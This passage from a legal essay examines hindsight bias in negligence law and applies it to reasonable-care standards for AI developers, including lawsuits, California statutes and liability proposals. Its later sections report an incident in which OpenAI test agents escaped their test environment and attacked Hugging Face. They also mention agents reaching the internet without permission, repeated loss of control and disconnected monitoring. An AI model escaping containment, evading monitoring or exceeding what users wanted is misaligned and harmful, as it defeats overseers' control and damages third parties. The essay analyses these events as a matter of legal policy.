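Rachlinski thinks courts should avoid asking for a judgment that people cannot make. Courts already avoid this in some areas. When a defendant repairs a hazard after an accident, courts keep evidence of the repair from the jury. In medical malpractice cases, courts have traditionally asked whether the doctor followed the profession's customary practice, which jurors can answer without estimating the risk themselves. According to Peters, Rachlinski argued in 1998 that courts should rely on standards fixed in advance, such as custom, in more kinds of cases.

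The main objection is that the standard may be too low. Learned Hand wrote in 1932 that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. Rachlinski accepts that customs can be poor when, for example, the people at risk have little information or bargaining power. Peters would let jurors hear about the custom without being bound by it. In one mock malpractice trial, jurors strongly favored a patient whose doctor had not ordered a mammogram. In a later experiment, that advantage disappeared when the defense told jurors that medical standards did not require the test.

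A fixed standard can also make people too cautious. Rachlinski describes a rule that English courts adopted in the 18th century for trustees, who invest money on behalf of others. Trustees were safe from liability if they bought government bonds, but had to cover any losses on almost anything else. The rule protected them from hindsight, but they tended to choose safe investments with low returns, so the people whose money they managed earned less.

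The business judgment rule gives company directors a different kind of protection. Courts do not hold them liable for business decisions that were merely negligent, partly because judges distrust their own hindsight. Without such a rule, courts can be harsh. Conklin cites a New Jersey court that in 1931 penalized the executors of an estate for not selling its stocks before the 1929 crash, on the grounds that "a crash was almost sure to occur". But a rule that excuses negligence also protects people who really were careless. Arkes and Cindy Schipani considered a similar rule for doctors but recommended bifurcated trials instead.

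Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler suggested raising the plaintiff's burden of proof to clear and convincing evidence. Suppose jurors take this to mean a 75% chance that the defendant was negligent. If hindsight raised their estimate from 40% to 60%, the defendant would now win, as he should. But a plaintiff with a 70% case would lose even if the jurors were unbiased. Rachlinski objects that such a reform "treats the symptom, not the disease", and could correct too little or too much. Peters prefers having the existing burden explained earlier in the trial, which led to more acquittals in a study of criminal cases.

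Schopp and Wexler worry that professions might weaken their guidelines if courts turn them into binding rules. In 1958 the American Psychiatric Association published recommended ratios of staff to patients. In 1966 a federal court cited these standards as evidence that some hospitals' treatment was inadequate. The association's next edition, in 1969, had no ratios. The association said it was impossible to set meaningful national figures, which may have been true, but the timing is suspicious. Schopp and Wexler also cite research on the American Bar Association, which deleted a requirement that lawyers be "efficient" from its draft ethics rules for fear that inefficiency would become malpractice. Professions might also write guidelines mainly to protect their members.

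Even a well-meant rule can lead to worse care in unusual cases. Under a strict duty to warn, Brown's therapist would protect herself by warning the man at the bar, though she believes this would drive Brown out of treatment and make an attack more likely. When a court required Alabama's state hospitals to pay patients for maintenance work, several states ended patient work programs, even for people who might have benefited. Schopp and Wexler would therefore have courts treat guidelines as evidence of reasonable care and reserve fixed rules for conduct that is never acceptable, such as assaulting a patient. They concede that this does not solve hindsight bias.

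Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen would avoid hindsight bias by using strict liability more widely or relying more on safety regulation. Under strict liability, jurors do not have to judge the defendant's care, but the rule requires even careful defendants to pay for the harm they cause, which under negligence happens only by mistake.

### Peters's case for caution

Peters opposes reforms that clearly favor defendants, at least until researchers know more about real trials. He argues mainly that other errors already help defendants. In one survey, four out of five jurors agreed that people are too quick to sue. In another study, anesthesiologists reviewed twelve malpractice cases and strongly disagreed with the jury in five. In four of those five, the reviewers thought the doctor had given inappropriate care, but the jury had cleared him or her. The reviewers may have been judging in hindsight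 themselves.

Most injured people never sue. Peters cites a New York study that found one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. Assuming the injuries were equally serious, doctors and hospitals would pay for only about 13% of the harm even if every claim succeeded and covered the whole loss. Hindsight bias may partly make up for this, so removing it alone could leave people with too little reason to be careful. Economists call this the problem of the second best, where fixing one of several flaws in a system can make the overall result worse.

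Hindsight bias could give firms more reason to take care, even though it also produces mistaken verdicts. In the earlier example of the 1,000 firms, a careless firm was five times as likely to have an accident as a careful one. If hindsight adds 20 percentage points to every firm's chance of losing in court after an accident, it adds five times as much to a careless firm's expected liability as to a careful firm's.

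The best reply is that errors in opposite directions do not cancel out for the people involved. A careful doctor who loses because of hindsight gains nothing when a careless colleague is never sued, and the colleague's patient still gets no compensation. No one knows whether the errors are similar in size. Peters's preferred reforms are also less neutral than he suggests. He calls bifurcation relatively even-handed, but defense verdicts rose from 34% to 56% with bifurcation, about as large an increase as one might fear from a change in the law.

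Peters's argument counts most against reforms that make every plaintiff less likely to win, such as a higher burden of proof. It counts much less against reforms that mainly spare careful defendants, which would make verdicts fairer and give people more reason to take care. Horowitz and Bordens's win rates and Conklin's probability estimates cannot show which reforms do this. Researchers would have to test each reform on cases with clearly careless defendants as well as cases with careful ones.

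## Reasonable-care standards for AI developers

American AI developers already have to take reasonable care, because ordinary negligence law covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them. State courts have not settled whether AI models count as products. If they do, developers would also be subject to some rules that do not depend on fault.

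Plaintiffs have begun to sue AI developers. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other things, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Families have also sued over suicides they blame on chatbots. In one case, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five other chatbot cases in January 2026. If most AI cases settle, hindsight bias will affect outcomes mainly through lawyers' predictions of what a jury would do.

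### Statutes and proposals

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how well the developer followed it, but neither factor would have been conclusive.

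SB 53, which California adopted the next year, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Reasonable care appears only in the findings, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". Another California law from 2025 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

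*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) seeks to limit the argument that harms from AI are too unpredictable to foresee. Developers cause some of that unpredictability themselves by choosing designs that perform well but are hard to interpret. Some state courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty at all. Abungu proposes that these courts accept broad categories of harm at this stage, such as physical injuries caused by autonomous agents through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still look closely at the facts when they decide breach and proximate cause, which is the requirement that the harm not be too remote from the careless act.

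This division may fit what psychologists know about hindsight. Under Abungu's rule, duty depends only on whether a general kind of harm was foreseeable, and hindsight did not significantly affect answers to the general question in Oeberst and Goeckenjan's experiment. Hindsight would remain a problem at breach, where jurors decide whether a particular precaution was worth taking.

Ramakrishnan also defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, but would make breach easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could reach the jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took care. Ramakrishnan proposes this partly because plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many of the people who understand these systems have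 worked for the developers or depend on them for access.

The rule is fair only if careful developers' models rarely malfunction in this way. Suppose a fifth of developers are careless and their models have a 5% chance of a serious malfunction each year, compared with 4% for careful developers' models. A malfunction then raises the probability that a developer was careless from 20% to only about 24%. A jury that found negligence on that evidence alone would mostly be blaming the developer for the outcome.

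### A $10 billion example

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a precaution that would prevent a possible $10 billion accident. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the precaution if the chance of the accident is above 0.2%, because 0.002 × $10 billion is $20 million. The developer's staff estimate the chance at 0.1%, for an expected loss of $10 million, and skip the precaution. Then the accident happens. Jurors, knowing that it happened, estimate that the chance beforehand was 0.3%, for an expected loss of $30 million, and find the developer negligent.

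The bias in this example is larger than the average Fischhoff found. Doubling the odds would raise a 0.1% risk to just under 0.2%, and the developer would narrowly win. The Duluth jurors at least had 60 years of river levels to go on, but nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% risk of an unprecedented accident from a 0.3% risk. The verdict therefore depends on a difference too small for any expert to measure.

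Hindsight reverses the verdict only because the break-even probability lies between the foresight and hindsight estimates. If the precaution cost $1 million, the break-even probability would be 0.01%, and the developer would be negligent on either estimate. If the precaution cost $100 million, the break-even probability would be 1%, and the developer would not be negligent on either.

Cases about the very largest harms may often be clear-cut. In one of Ramakrishnan's illustrations, a developer chooses among three safety regimes to reduce the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. The comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the next best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%, which lowers the expected loss by $800 million. The extra spending would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a quarter as much. A jury would not need hindsight to find that a developer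 that refused to pay for it was negligent.

Negligence is harder to judge when no known precaution would have helped. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, argues that negligence law cannot deal with such cases. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find it negligent to develop or release the model at all. That answers Weil's objection, but it increases the scope for hindsight bias. Jurors would have to weigh all the model's benefits, many of which go to people not involved in the case, against every way it might have gone wrong, after spending weeks hearing about one particular failure.

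### Are AI cases more exposed to hindsight?

A jury in a malpractice case can consider what doctors normally do. Frontier AI has little settled custom and few past accidents, so jurors have less evidence of how the risk looked before the event. Developers also warn publicly about many dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Most of these warnings have not come true, but after an accident the plaintiff's lawyer will cite the one that predicted it.

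On the other hand, developers often leave better records than most defendants. They test models before release and write dated reports on the results, and some invite outside evaluators to do the same. Some also write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A jury with these documents does not have to rely on someone's memory of how things looked at the time, whereas the Duluth jurors partly did.

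Good records do not remove hindsight bias. LeBourgeois and colleagues found it in psychiatrists who worked from a hospital chart. Those psychiatrists at least had a professional norm to judge the care by, which AI developers lack. An outside evaluation that called the risk low may also have been too generous. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the evaluation groups, that some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies, and that the groups need the companies' cooperation to test their models.

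No one seems to have tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge an AI developer's decision. The closest research is on doctors who use AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the problem than when the system had also missed it. They tended to side with the radiologist more often when told the system's error rate.

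The radiologist study did not test hindsight bias, because every participant knew that the radiologist had missed something and that the patient had suffered for it. The defendant was also a user of the AI system, not its developer. But the study found that an ignored flag looks less damning to people who know how often flags are wrong, and the same could be true of a warning in a developer's files.

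### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

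California's suit against OpenAI claims unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A judge, rather than a jury, would probably decide much of the case, since it is mostly about orders and penalties. The judge may still have to consider what OpenAI should have expected, while knowing what happened.

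Hugging Face might struggle to win a negligence suit, for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging anything. The company still has to spend money on understanding the threat and protecting itself, but negligence law usually gives no compensation for purely financial losses like these. Abungu's proposal would not help, because it covers only personal injury.

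Bonta's best evidence of foreseeability dates from before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI disclosed both events in a technical report in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anyone who knew in May that agents had reached the internet could have foreseen, without the benefit of hindsight, that they might do it again.

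It is less clear that OpenAI should have expected an attack on another company, let alone one of this size. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the incident as "far more severe than I expected". Cotra, one of the outside investigators, already knew about the attack when the investigation began but had assumed that it involved only a few agents, not the roughly 700 that took part. However, a developer can be negligent without foreseeing the full extent of the harm, and a much smaller attack might have justified stopping the test.

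To judge the June 27 decision, a court would need to know how many similar alerts staff had investigated and how many had proved harmless. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If staff knew about many of these incidents by June, they had the kind of base rate that AI cases usually lack. Incidents that OpenAI discovered later are much weaker evidence of what it should have expected at the time.

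The attack also changes how OpenAI's earlier safety findings look. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, "High" for cybersecurity capability. It also reported that the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself, but that it went beyond what users wanted more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. The limit on the model's capability might have reassured a reader before the attack, but in hindsight its tendency to exceed what users wanted looks like the warning. Neither finding is strong evidence about this incident, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

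People who wrote about the incident afterward tended to make the warnings sound clearer. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI in a letter that it had been "on notice of the risks". They took their examples from press reports, such as an account of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. These examples may well have been real warnings, but journalists found them by looking back after the attack. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web reported this as a stronger admission in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI did not claim this in the sentence quoted here.

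OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July. In a negligence case, the first point would be an argument from custom, which a court could consider but would not have to follow. The point has some support, since Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Such incidents may happen even to careful developers, in which case a jury should infer little from one, or the whole industry may have been careless.

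One of California Attorney General Bonta's allegations, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, is much less vulnerable to hindsight bias. If OpenAI wrote those policies before the attack, a court can check whether the company followed them and does not need to estimate how likely the attack was.

### Safe harbors, strict liability and contemporaneous records

A safe harbor for AI would protect a developer from negligence liability if it had met a standard fixed in advance. The court would only have to check compliance, but someone would have to write a good standard. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks, so a safe harbor for following those frameworks would let each company choose how careful to be. Public rules can also fail to cover the dangerous activity. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them and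 report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a model goes on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never put on the market.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could consider something close to the reverse of a safe harbor. A developer that caused a catastrophe would pay extra if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was already using and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Jurors would not have to decide from scratch whether the precaution was worthwhile, because another company had already judged that it was. After an accident, however, a plaintiff could use hindsight to search every competitor's practices for the one that would have helped.

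Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan objects that it would discourage developers from offering capabilities that mostly benefit other people. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused code its model wrote, it would have a strong reason to make the model refuse to write that code, even for the many users with good intentions.

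Strict liability also works badly when the developer cannot pay for the harm. In the illustration with the $200 billion catastrophe, the developer has only $5 billion to lose. The table shows what each safety regime would cost the developer under strict liability, assuming the prices are the full cost of each regime.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected liability, capped at $5 billion | Total cost to developer |
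|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. A negligence rule can improve on this because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If the developer were sure that a jury would consider the advanced regime reasonable care, it would spend $50 million on that regime and face no liability, which is cheaper than $60 million.

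Hindsight bias could remove this advantage. If the developer expected to lose more than 40% of the time despite using the advanced regime, the basic one would be cheaper again, so harsher juries would make the developer less careful. On these figures, negligence would also give the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, though Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive would be significant. Even if the developer were certain to lose in court with the basic regime, it would expect to pay $60 million in total, against $200 million for the comprehensive one.

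Developers that could not pay for a catastrophe have too little reason to prevent one. Hindsight bias does not solve this problem, because a higher chance of losing in court does not raise the cap on what a developer can pay. Suppose the developer in the $10 billion example has $5 billion and the true risk is 0.3%. Even if it is certain to lose in court after a catastrophe, it expects to pay only $15 million, so it will not spend $20 million on the precaution. For harms that a developer can afford, a bias toward plaintiffs may be a useful correction, much as Peters argued about the many injured patients who never sue.

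A developer facing a ruinous judgment might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. Hindsight bias would make the gamble more tempting by making a ruinous judgment more likely.

The remaining option is to keep the negligence standard but judge care mainly on records from before the accident, such as test results, risk reports and objections from staff. Experts could work from a file that ends before the accident, as they might in an outcome-blind trial. Jurors could also see the warnings that did not come true alongside the one that did, which would help a developer roughly as the error rate helped the radiologists. This approach seems better than a safe harbor while standards are immature, because a developer that ignored a clear warning could not avoid liability just by complying with a weak rule.

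Applying a reasonable-care standard to AI developers depends on their keeping honest records and handing them over. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If a developer withholds what it knew, jurors have good reason to give the accident itself more weight, as Sanchirico's argument about private knowledge implies.

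Keeping records also creates a risk for developers, because a company that looks for dangers produces documents that a plaintiff will later quote. Even a memo describing a danger as remote can look damning after the harm occurs. Ramakrishnan argues that any kind of liability gives developers some reason not to investigate. Legislatures could respond by imposing extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or that do not hire credible outside evaluators.

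Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. Because these reviewers judge precautions before an accident, knowledge of the accident can't bias them. They can also require precautions from developers that could not pay for the harm an accident would cause.
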